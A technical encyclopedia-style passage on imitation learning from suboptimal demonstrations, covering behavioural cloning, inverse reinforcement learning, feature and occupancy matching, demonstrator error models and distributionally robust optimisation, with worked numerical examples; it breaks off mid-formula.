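# Distributionally robust imitation learning from suboptimal demonstrations

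## Imitation learning when no reward is given

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the learner, learns a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. Each recording is called a demonstration, and whoever or whatever performs the task is the demonstrator (many papers say "expert", regardless of skill). Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and game playing, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also uses it as a framework for studying how language models generate text. Distributionally robust imitation learning uses the same mathematical objects, but prepares the learner for the worst demonstrator compatible with the recordings, in case the real one made mistakes.

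People usually use learning from demonstrations because nobody can write down the goal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the right weights for these factors. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. It is much easier to show a learner driver what to do than to specify the weights.

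### Decision processes without a reward

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. An MDP also has a distribution p₀ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and a reward function R(s,a) that scores each action in each state. In imitation learning the reward function is not given, and Abbeel and Ng write MDP\R for the model without it.

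A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every step. A time-dependent policy may change its rule from step to step, which makes sense when the task ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. For example, a driver should move over one junction before the exit but need not do so ten junctions before it. A mixed policy picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout.

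Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The value of the policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

When the reward R is known, planning or reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the highest value. The imitation learner has only demonstrated trajectories and aims to do about as well as the demonstrator on a reward it never observes.

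### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as supervised learning. It splits the demonstrations into state-action pairs and trains a policy, such as a neural network, to predict the action from the state. This requires neither a model of the environment nor trial and error.

The learner's own actions determine which states it meets next, so a small error can carry it into a state that no demonstration contains, where its next prediction is worse. This mismatch between training and deployment is called covariate shift. In the classical analysis, a learner that disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of steps over a horizon of H makes about εH errors. Each error can lose up to H steps of reward, so the total loss can reach the order of εH². With one error per thousand steps, εH² is 10 out of a possible 100 units of reward when H is 100, and 40 out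 of 200 when H is 200.

Foster and colleagues showed that quadratic growth in the horizon H is too pessimistic for some common cases. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(a|s) for each demonstrated action. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the same policy is used at every step, the bound on the reward gap between learner and demonstrator grows only linearly with H. For stochastic demonstrators, quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward held to a fixed scale, the gap did not grow with the horizon. They still expect that the instabilities practitioners report are real, and think current theory is too coarse to capture them.

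Another remedy is to let the learner act and ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches, as the DAgger algorithm does. This requires a demonstrator who is still available, but often there is only a log of past demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is a good choice, then computes a policy for that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares it with cloning, using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the demonstrator never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might find that the demonstrated routes tend to have high speed limits and few stop signs, and the robot can look for such roads anywhere. This takes more computation, because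 many algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and solving a full reinforcement learning problem for it. They also need either a model of the environment or the chance to act in it.

Observed behaviour alone also cannot identify the reward, because a large set of rewards fits any given behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal. Excluding the zero reward still leaves many candidates. Doubling a reward does not change which policies are optimal. Neither does adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where h is any bounded function of the state, because the discounted sum of these additions is −h(s₀) for every policy.

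Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the possible rewards. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Maximum entropy methods choose the model of behaviour that assumes as little as possible beyond the data. Econometricians face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices, such as workers' choices among job offers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that their standard model, suitably normalised, is identical to the maximum entropy model.

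### Feature expectations

If the aim is only to act as well as the demonstrator, the learner can do without the true reward. Abbeel and Ng's argument for this starts from a list of features, φ₁ to φₖ, which are measurable properties of a state and action, such as "in the middle lane" or "has just collided". They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), with the weights w unknown. Now define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted totals of the features that it accumulates on average:

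μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value, whatever w is, so the learner can achieve the demonstrator's value by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations, without knowing w. If the two vectors of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, then the values differ by at most ε, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that matching feature expectations suffices for imitation but does not identify the weights.

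The learner has to estimate the demonstrator's totals by averaging over the recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of trajectories is at least

2k / (ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

For ten features, a 5% chance of failure, and a tolerance of 0.1/(1−γ), the formula gives about 12,000 trajectories. That tolerance is a tenth of the largest total that a feature between 0 and 1 can reach. This is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer trajectories may be enough. The formula does not depend on the number of states, so a very large environment needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features.

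The guarantee holds in full only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Otherwise, it weakens in proportion to the largest difference between the true reward and the closest such sum.

### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

Feature expectations compress a policy into k numbers. The occupancy measure keeps one number for every pair of state and action, namely the discounted number of visits that the policy makes to the pair on average:

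ρ(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

Here 1(·) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Over an infinite trajectory, the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1−γ). Some authors, including Kang, multiply by 1−γ so that the entries form a probability distribution. Value and feature expectations are both weighted sums of the entries: V(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) R(s,a) and μ(π) = Σ ρ(s,a) φ(s,a), with both sums over all state-action pairs.

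Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because visits have to come from somewhere. For every state s′,

Σₐ ρ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) ρ(s,a)

The left side counts the visits to s′. The right side counts the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere, much as the water leaving a pipe junction must equal the water entering it. These equations are the Bellman flow constraints. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that they are sufficient as well as necessary: any non-negative ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, which one recovers by dividing,

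π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σₐ′ ρ(s,a′)

The division fails in a state with no visits. *ROIL* (Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by assuming that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

The change of variables is useful because value is a linear function of ρ but a complicated function of the action probabilities, which multiply together along a trajectory. The constraints on ρ are also linear, so a search over all stationary policies becomes a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The change also simplifies mixed policies, which are lotteries over policies. The occupancy measure of a lottery is the weighted average of the policies' occupancy measures. Since an average of solutions to linear equations is also a solution, some stationary policy has exactly the same occupancy measure as the lottery.

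Time-dependent policies need a separate table for each step. If ρₜ(s,a) is the probability of being in s and taking a at step t, the flow constraint links each table to the next: Σₐ ρₜ₊₁(s′,a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) ρₜ(s,a), and p₀ fixes the first table.

### An example with two lanes

Suppose a car is always in either the right or the left lane, and at each step it can stay or change lanes. Both actions always succeed. The car starts in the right lane, and γ = ½, so the entries of any occupancy measure add up to 2.

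The first example policy flips a fair coin at each step in the right lane to decide whether to change lanes, and stays in the left lane once there. The chance that the car is still in the right lane at step t is (½)ᵗ, and the discount is also (½)ᵗ, so the discounted visits to the right lane are 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. These split equally into 2/3 for staying and 2/3 for changing. The left lane gets the remaining 2/3, all for staying. Both flow constraints hold. The right lane's 4/3 equals 1 for the start plus half of the 2/3 from staying there. The left lane's 2/3 equals half the sum of 2/3 from staying and 2/3 from arriving.

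A second policy changes lane at every step. The car is on the right at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the right lane again gets 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, which leaves 2/3 for the left lane. One feature is 1 whenever the car is on the left, and another is 1 whenever it changes lane.

| | Coin-flip policy | Always-change policy |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(right, stay) | 2/3 | 0 |
| ρ(right, change) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
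| ρ(left, stay) | 2/3 | 0 |
| ρ(left, change) | 0 | 2/3 |
| Feature expectation, left lane | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Feature expectation, lane changes | 2/3 | 2 |

If the reward depends only on being in the left lane, with weight w, both policies are worth 2w/3, although one drives smoothly and the other keeps swerving. A learner that matched only this feature could end up with either. If the true reward is 3 for each step on the left and −1 for each lane change, the first policy is worth 3 · 2/3 − 2/3 = 4/3 and the second is worth 2 − 2 = 0. Matching both features would rule out the swerving policy.

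### Zero-sum games and the minimax value

Robust methods treat learning as a two-player zero-sum game between the learner and an opponent, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. Suppose the learner picks a row of a table, the opponent picks a column, and the learner's loss is the number where they meet. Let the first row be (0, 3) and the second (1, 0). A learner that must commit to one row and reveal it should take the second, where it loses at most 1. It does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing the row at random. If it plays the first row with probability ¼, it loses ¾ on average against either column. The opponent can guarantee an average gain of ¾ by playing the first column with probability ¾. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the players' best guarantees are always equal in a finite game when both may randomise, so it makes no difference which player announces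 a mixed strategy first. This shared number is called the minimax value. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, by Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, relies on a more general form of the theorem, in which each player chooses a point from a closed, bounded, convex set and the payoff is linear in each choice separately. Occupancy measures form such a set, so the two players can choose whole policies instead of rows and columns.

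## What consistent optimality means and how demonstrations depart from it

Most imitation learning methods rest on one assumption about the demonstrator: every demonstration comes from a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for one fixed reward function. Written out, there is a single reward R and a small number ε such that the policy πᵢ behind each demonstration i satisfies

V(πᵢ) ≥ max V(π) − ε

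where the maximum runs over all policies and R determines every value V. This is consistent optimality, and it combines three claims. A single reward explains all the demonstrations. The demonstrator maximises that reward, apart from a small shortfall. The same small shortfall covers every demonstration, so none is much worse than the rest. Each claim can fail without the others. Drivers who all want to get home quickly share a reward but may differ greatly in skill, and one excellent driver may want speed on weekdays and scenery on Sundays.

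Abbeel and Ng did not need the full assumption of consistent optimality. They describe a demonstrator who is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward, and their guarantee holds even if the demonstrator fails, because it is only that the learner will do about as well as the demonstrator. The assumption matters when the goal is good behaviour rather than behaviour only as good as the demonstrations.

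### How demonstrators fall short

Scattered slips are errors that occur at random, regardless of their consequences. A driver who presses the wrong pedal once in a thousand times is as likely to slip near a cliff as in an empty car park. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) attribute part of the variation in human demonstrations to this kind of imprecision in seeing and moving.

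Under Boltzmann noise, the demonstrator is less likely to make a mistake when the mistake would lose more value. It picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s,a)), where Q\*(s,a) is the value of taking that action and then behaving optimally, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. With two actions and β = 1, it picks the better action 73% of the time if that action is worth one unit more than the other, and over 99% of the time if it is worth five units more.

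Mixed skill means that some demonstrations are much better than others, because several people recorded them or because one person was learning or tired.

A systematic bias makes the demonstrator err in the same direction whenever the same situation arises. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists hyperbolic discounting (weighting the near future so heavily that plans change as time passes), myopia and false beliefs as examples. Collecting more demonstrations averages out random errors but does not remove a systematic bias.

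Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means stopping once a result is acceptable. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) give the example of a novice landing a simulated lunar module, where a slow and jerky landing is good enough if the module doesn't crash. They call a trajectory acceptable if its cost is below a threshold, and both the threshold and the weights that define the cost can differ between demonstrations. Satisficing can therefore violate all three parts of consistent optimality at once.

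Real recordings mix these departures, and a novice may well be clumsy, biased and easily satisfied.

### What each method learns from imperfect demonstrations

Behavioural cloning learns which actions the demonstrator took, so the result depends on how the clone uses their frequencies. Suppose that 70% of demonstrations turn left at a junction, which is correct, and 30% turn right. A clone trained with the logarithmic loss also turns left 70% of the time, and gets through ten such junctions without an error only 3% of the time, whereas a clone that always takes the most common action makes no errors. Ziebart and colleagues say that taking the most common action is generally the best cloning can do with several noisy demonstrators. Doing so removes slips and Boltzmann noise wherever the right action is still the most frequent. It does not correct a bias that makes the wrong action the most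 frequent, and it also fails when most of the demonstrators are unskilled. Shah and colleagues add that a clone minimises prediction errors, which may have little to do with the costs the demonstrator cares about.

Feature matching reproduces the demonstrators' average performance, and their slips, noise and bias all count at full weight in that average. Its guarantee limits how much better than the demonstrator the learner can be, as well as how much worse. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, however, produces a set of policies that a designer can inspect before choosing one. The designer might choose one that outperforms the demonstrator, but the improvement then comes from the designer's judgement.

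Imperfect demonstrations also change the kind of policy that feature matching returns. The feature expectations that policies can achieve form a convex region, and an optimal policy for a non-zero linear reward lies on its edge. If a demonstrator's average lies strictly inside the region, a small step from it in the direction of any non-zero weight vector w stays inside and earns more reward under w, so the demonstrator is optimal only for w = 0. Chen, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer*, point out that noisy behaviour may leave only such degenerate rewards. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can still match a point inside the region by mixing policies from its edge. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, the learner follows one policy 80% of the time and two others 10% each. Many mixtures would match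 equally well, and Chen and colleagues report that switching between such policies often imitates poorly in practice.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for weights that make each demonstration better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. For a demonstration with features f(ξ̃), the penalty is

max [ w·f(ξ) + L(ξ) ] − w·f(ξ̃)

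where the maximum runs over all trajectories ξ and L(ξ) counts, for example, the states on ξ that the demonstration did not visit. The method minimises the average penalty plus a small multiple of the squared length of w. It allows a demonstration to miss the margin at a price, so it tolerates some imperfection.

With enough noise, however, the weights collapse to zero. Consider a single choice among three actions, with L equal to 1 for any action other than the demonstrated one. The demonstrator picks the best action 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. Give the best action a score of t, between 0 and 1, and the others a score of 0. Demonstrations of the best action then have a penalty of 1 − t and the others have a penalty of 1 + t, so the average is

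0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t

which is smallest at t = 0. One can check that no other set of scores does better. All three actions tie, and the learner has no reason to prefer the one that the demonstrator preferred. If the demonstrator picks the best action 60% of the time, the average becomes 1 − 0.2t, and the method correctly settles on t = 1. The best action has to account for more than half of the choices, whereas cloning the most common action would have succeeded at 40%. In statistical terms the method is not Fisher consistent: even with unlimited data and rich features, it may not minimise the loss it was built for. Chen and colleagues derive this from the same flaw in a standard method for classification.

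MaxEnt IRL, which is also the solution of a game against a worst-case demonstrator, builds noise into the model. In an environment without randomness, it assigns each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−w·f(ξ)), where f now lists costs, and chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. At the best fit, the model's average features equal those of the demonstrations. A learner that samples trajectories from the model therefore performs as well, on average, as the demonstrations, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) offers the same performance guarantees as earlier methods.

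The learner can also plan the lowest-cost trajectory under the fitted weights. If the errors follow the exponential formula, then with enough data the weights are correct in every way that affects behaviour, and the plan leaves the errors out. Ziebart and colleagues accept that this can produce behaviour better than any demonstration, but they object that the formula makes the method sensitive to poor outliers. If the weights give one trajectory a cost 8 units higher than another's, the higher-cost trajectory is about 3,000 times less likely under the model. If a third of the data looks like that trajectory, the fit can accommodate it only by changing the weights.

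The researchers tested this with people moving a computer cursor to a target. The trajectories that MaxEnt IRL produced were at least as good on every cost feature as 50% of the demonstrations. After the researchers removed selected poor data, the figure rose to 72%. However, they describe this cleaning as more art than science, and it requires someone to know which demonstrations are poor.

### Three demonstrations, one of them poor

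This example shows how a single poor demonstration affects an average. Each trajectory has two non-negative cost features, f₁ and f₂, such as time and jerkiness. Physical limits mean that f₁ + f₂ is at least 4 for any achievable behaviour. Two good demonstrations have features (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a poor one has (6, 6).

Without the poor demonstration, the average is (2, 2), which is on the limit of what anyone can achieve. With it, the average is about (3.33, 3.33). If the two costs matter equally, the total cost is 4 for each good demonstration, 12 for the poor one, and 6.67 for a learner that matches the average. The learner is worse than both good demonstrations, (1, 3) and (3, 1), on both features, so its total cost is higher than theirs whatever positive weights the demonstrators use.

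Satisficing demonstrators may also reject the learner's behaviour. Suppose the three accept total costs of up to 5, 5 and 13. The learner's cost of 6.67 is below their average threshold of 7.67, but two of the three would reject it. Shah and colleagues make the general point that matching the average only guarantees acceptable behaviour on average.

In this example, MaxEnt IRL does better if the learner plans with the fitted weights. The data are symmetric in the two features, so the fitted weights are equal, and planning with them gives a total cost of 4. If the poor demonstration is instead (3, 9), the average becomes (2.33, 4.33). The demonstrators now seem to tolerate a lot of f₂, so the fit gives f₂ the smaller weight, and the lowest-cost plan under those weights is (0, 4), which has as much f₂ as the limit allows. If f₂ matters even slightly more than f₁, that is the worst point on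 the line f₁ + f₂ = 4. An outlier can therefore do more harm by suggesting the wrong trade-off than by being bad on both features.

How accurate does an inferred reward have to be before planning with it is worthwhile? Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and let d be the largest difference in any feature expectation between the learned policy and the truly optimal one. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrations' average value if that average falls short of the optimum by more than

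d + 2e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the reward reduces this margin by 2. There is room for such errors when the demonstrator is mediocre, but almost none when the demonstrator is close to optimal.

### Separating a reward from the errors made in pursuing it

Behaviour alone is not enough to learn both a demonstrator's reward and their errors, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). A planner that outputs π regardless of the reward is consistent with every reward function, so even an observer who knows the policy perfectly cannot rule any of them out.

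This ambiguity is worse than the one in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where watching an optimal demonstrator in many different environments gradually narrows down the reward. When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown, watching more environments may not narrow it down, because any behavior can be explained by changing the assumed planner instead of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem from earlier work on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the learner adopts, some possible reward makes its regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) at least half of the largest regret possible.

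Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together, and argue that this preference does not help. Three absurd explanations take hardly any more code than the policy itself:

- a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π, paired with a reward of zero;
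- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, paired with the negative of that reward.

No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the explanation's planner on its reward reproduces the policy. These three explanations are therefore already close to the minimum length, and a realistic account of human biases is probably longer. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans to get the reverse of what they want. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language that favours the sensible answer, but that would mean assuming the answer in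 advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which define what counts as an error and cannot be derived from observations. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

Several recent papers study how much an observer can infer about the reward under a given assumption about the demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning the task. If the observer knows only that the demonstrator's average regret will vanish over time, the observer can infer the preferred action in each state but in general nothing else about the reward. If the demonstrator's choices are Boltzmann, the observer can bound the error in the whole reward function, and the bound depends on how often the demonstrator visited each state. When the frequency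 of errors depends on how bad they are, the observer can learn which of two bad actions is worse, which a perfect demonstrator never shows.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) models people who reason correctly from distorted experience, for example by discounting negative feedback. Such a person can keep choosing a worse option forever. If the distortion is fixed, an observer may never be able to tell a biased person in one environment from an unbiased person in another by their actions. An observer who can intervene does better with confirmation bias, where the distortion depends on what the person already believes, because a run of deliberately unrewarded trials is enough to identify the bias. A learner with only a log of past demonstrations can't run those trials.

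*Supervised Reward Inference* instead trains a model to predict rewards from arbitrarily suboptimal behaviour. This training requires examples whose rewards are already known, and those examples replace the normative assumption.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Most methods assume that their model of the demonstrator is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how far the real demonstrator can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. They considered a learner with unlimited data, which finds a reward that exactly reproduces the observed policy under its model. They checked whether this reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

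A learner that assumes the demonstrator is optimal has no protection against any departure from optimality. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann finds the right optimal policies if and only if the real demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest probability. This broad condition covers a driver who makes scattered slips, and a mixed group in which the best action is still the most popular one in each state. It excludes a bias that makes a worse action the most likely. Ranking all policies correctly has a stricter requirement, that the demonstrator is Boltzmann, though its β may differ from the one the learner assumes.

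For the version of the maximum entropy model used in stochastic environments, the ranking stays correct only if the error is a wrong value for the parameter that sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. This model differs from Boltzmann noise on Q\* because it values each action on the assumption that later actions will also be noisy. The action it makes most likely may therefore not be the best one under noiseless play. MaxEnt IRL thus protects only against noise that follows its own formula.

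These results also assume that the learner can represent a reward that reproduces the observed policy. With only a few features, such a reward may not exist, and the fit can only be approximate, as it was with the demonstration at (3, 9).

A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment is even more damaging, because even the optimal policies may be wrong under all the standard models. For example, the learner cannot detect a term γh(s′) − h(s) added to the reward, because it cancels out for a demonstrator who discounts by γ. If the correct discount factor is γ′, the term no longer cancels and leaves an extra reward of (γ − γ′)h(s′) at each step. The function h can be arbitrarily large. If γ − γ′ is 0.01 and h is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state earns a spurious bonus of 10.

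A small mistake in the model can cause a large mistake in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A learner that uses a standard model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor or environment model is even slightly wrong. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward in the learner's model, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 1 after an arbitrarily small change to the observed policy. For example, suppose two demonstrators barely care which lane they drive in, but one slightly prefers the left and the other the right. Both choose lanes almost at random, so a tiny disturbance can make one look like the other even though their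 preferences are opposite.

These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Strong preferences are easier to infer from demonstrations than those of the two drivers, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might remove some of the bad examples. They also mainly want to discover what people want, and say that for imitation an inaccurate reward is acceptable if it still helps the learner behave well. Feature matching, for instance, does not rely on finding the right reward. The danger is greatest for a learner that uses the inferred reward to plan how to outperform the demonstrator, or that uses it in a new environment.

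*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) makes a similar distinction for the setting where the learner chooses what to observe. A wrong guess about the amount of noise only rescales the inferred reward. But if the demonstrator follows the noise model exactly while pursuing a reward slightly different from the true one, every demonstration fits the mistaken reward perfectly, and more data can only make the learner more certain of it.

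### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

A learner can also replace the noise model with a bound on each demonstrator's errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared bound εₖ on how far that demonstrator falls short of optimal under the true reward. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every bound. These bounds are the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for. A reward that reverses a demonstrator's aims would normally make the demonstrator look far worse than declared, so the learner can reject it.

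In the example with three demonstrations, let f₁ have weight x and f₂ weight 1 − x. The optimal behaviour incurs only the feature with the lower weight, so its cost is 4 times that weight. Declaring that (1, 3) is within 1 unit of optimal excludes every x below 1/3, because f₂ would then weigh so much that incurring 3 units of it would put the demonstration more than 1 unit from optimal. The same declaration for (3, 1) excludes every x above 2/3. Together, the two declarations leave the range from 1/3 to 2/3, with equal weights in the middle.

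The demonstration (6, 6) has cost 6 for every x. If its declared bound is 6, it excludes no weights and so does no harm, whereas it does harm the average. If its declared bound is 4, its exact shortfall under equal weights, it excludes everything except x = 1/2. A bad demonstrator can therefore be very informative if its shortfall is known precisely. An overoptimistic bound of 1 would exclude all weights.

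Kim and colleagues prove general versions of this. They measure error by how far the truly optimal policy could fall short of the best policy under a reward the learner has not ruled out. The error is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their declared bounds are small. It can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every badly wrong reward would make some demonstrator who is already near their declared bound exceed it. They also construct datasets on which a MaxEnt estimator's error stays fixed while the guaranteed error of their own method shrinks towards zero.

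Their main experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest, so all were poor but in different ways. Of the remaining rewards, the learner chose the one that most favoured the demonstrators over a weak baseline policy. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. For MaxEnt IRL, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fits pooled data in which ignoring a portal is always the usual behaviour. Both methods used the same settings for every demonstrator, so the advantage did not come from knowing which demonstrators were better.

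A second experiment applied the idea to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that require up to five calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned model preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. MaxEnt IRL averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The main difficulty is obtaining the bounds. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not be available, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. But measuring performance requires an independent standard of good behaviour, which imitation learning usually lacks.

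## Which part of the problem the worst case is taken over

A learner can optimize for the worst case over a set of possibilities even when the quality of each demonstrator is unknown. How this affects its treatment of the demonstrators' errors depends on which part of the problem may vary. If only road friction varies, for example, the learner copies the demonstrator more closely, including the errors. If the weight of each demonstration varies, the learner may copy rare errors more often than ordinary behavioral cloning does, or not at all.

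### Distributionally robust optimisation

Most machine learning minimises the average loss on the recorded data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the largest average loss that any distribution in a chosen set can produce. Call this set U, the ambiguity set. The learner looks for the policy π that minimises

max { E[ ℓ(π, x) ] : x ∼ Q, Q ∈ U }

where ℓ(π, x) is the loss of π on the data point x. One can picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the distribution Q that suits it worst. The guarantee covers every distribution in U and nothing outside it.

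Researchers build ambiguity sets in several ways. A moment set contains every distribution with given averages, such as a mean speed of 50 km/h. A divergence ball contains every distribution whose divergence from the data is at most some radius. An f-divergence compares a distribution Q with the data distribution D point by point, by averaging f(Q(x)/D(x)) over D, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(u) = ½|u − 1| gives the total variation distance, the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

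Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves. In its simplest form, it is the same for moving 10% of the probability by three metres as for moving 30% by one metre. An adversary limited by Wasserstein distance can shift recorded positions to nearby unrecorded ones, while one limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence can only change the weights of the recorded points.

Suppose 90% of a driving log comes from open road, where a policy has a loss of 0.1, and 10% comes from tunnels, where it has a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.19. An adversary with a total variation budget of 0.2 moves 20% of the probability from open road to tunnels, which raises the average to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37. A learner that minimises this worst-case average puts more weight on reducing the loss in tunnels.

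Papers on "distributionally robust imitation learning" take the worst case over different parts of the problem. Bashiri and colleagues use an ambiguity set of demonstrator policies. A 2025 paper by Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues has the same main title, *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, but addresses disturbances and modelling errors. Other methods take the worst case over the unknown reward, the environment or the weights on the data.

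### When the environment changes

A robot's motors may weaken after someone records the demonstrations. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning*, prepare the learner for such changes by letting the adversary choose the transition probabilities. For each state and action, the distribution of the next state may differ from the original by at most κ in total variation. The demonstrator's policy π_D stays the same, but in a changed environment it leads to different states. For each allowed environment, the learner's disagreement with π_D is averaged over the states that π_D would visit there, and the learner minimises the largest of these averages.

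The learner has no data from these other environments. However, changing every transition by at most κ changes the demonstrator's distribution over states by at most

γκ / (1 − γ)

in total variation. Panaganti and colleagues can therefore replace the set of environments with a ball of this radius around the recorded states. Since the ball contains every distribution that the environments can produce, its worst case is at least as bad as theirs.

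The radius obtained in this step grows with the horizon. With κ = 0.01, it is 0.09 when γ = 0.9 and 0.99 when γ = 0.99. The maximum distance between two distributions is 1, so in the second case a 1% change in each transition allows almost any distribution over states. The guarantee may then require good imitation in nearly every state.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, show how to compute the worst case without searching over distributions. For a ball of radius ε, it equals the smallest value, over all numbers λ, of

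E[ (ℓ − λ)₊ ] + ε (ℓ_max − λ)₊ + λ

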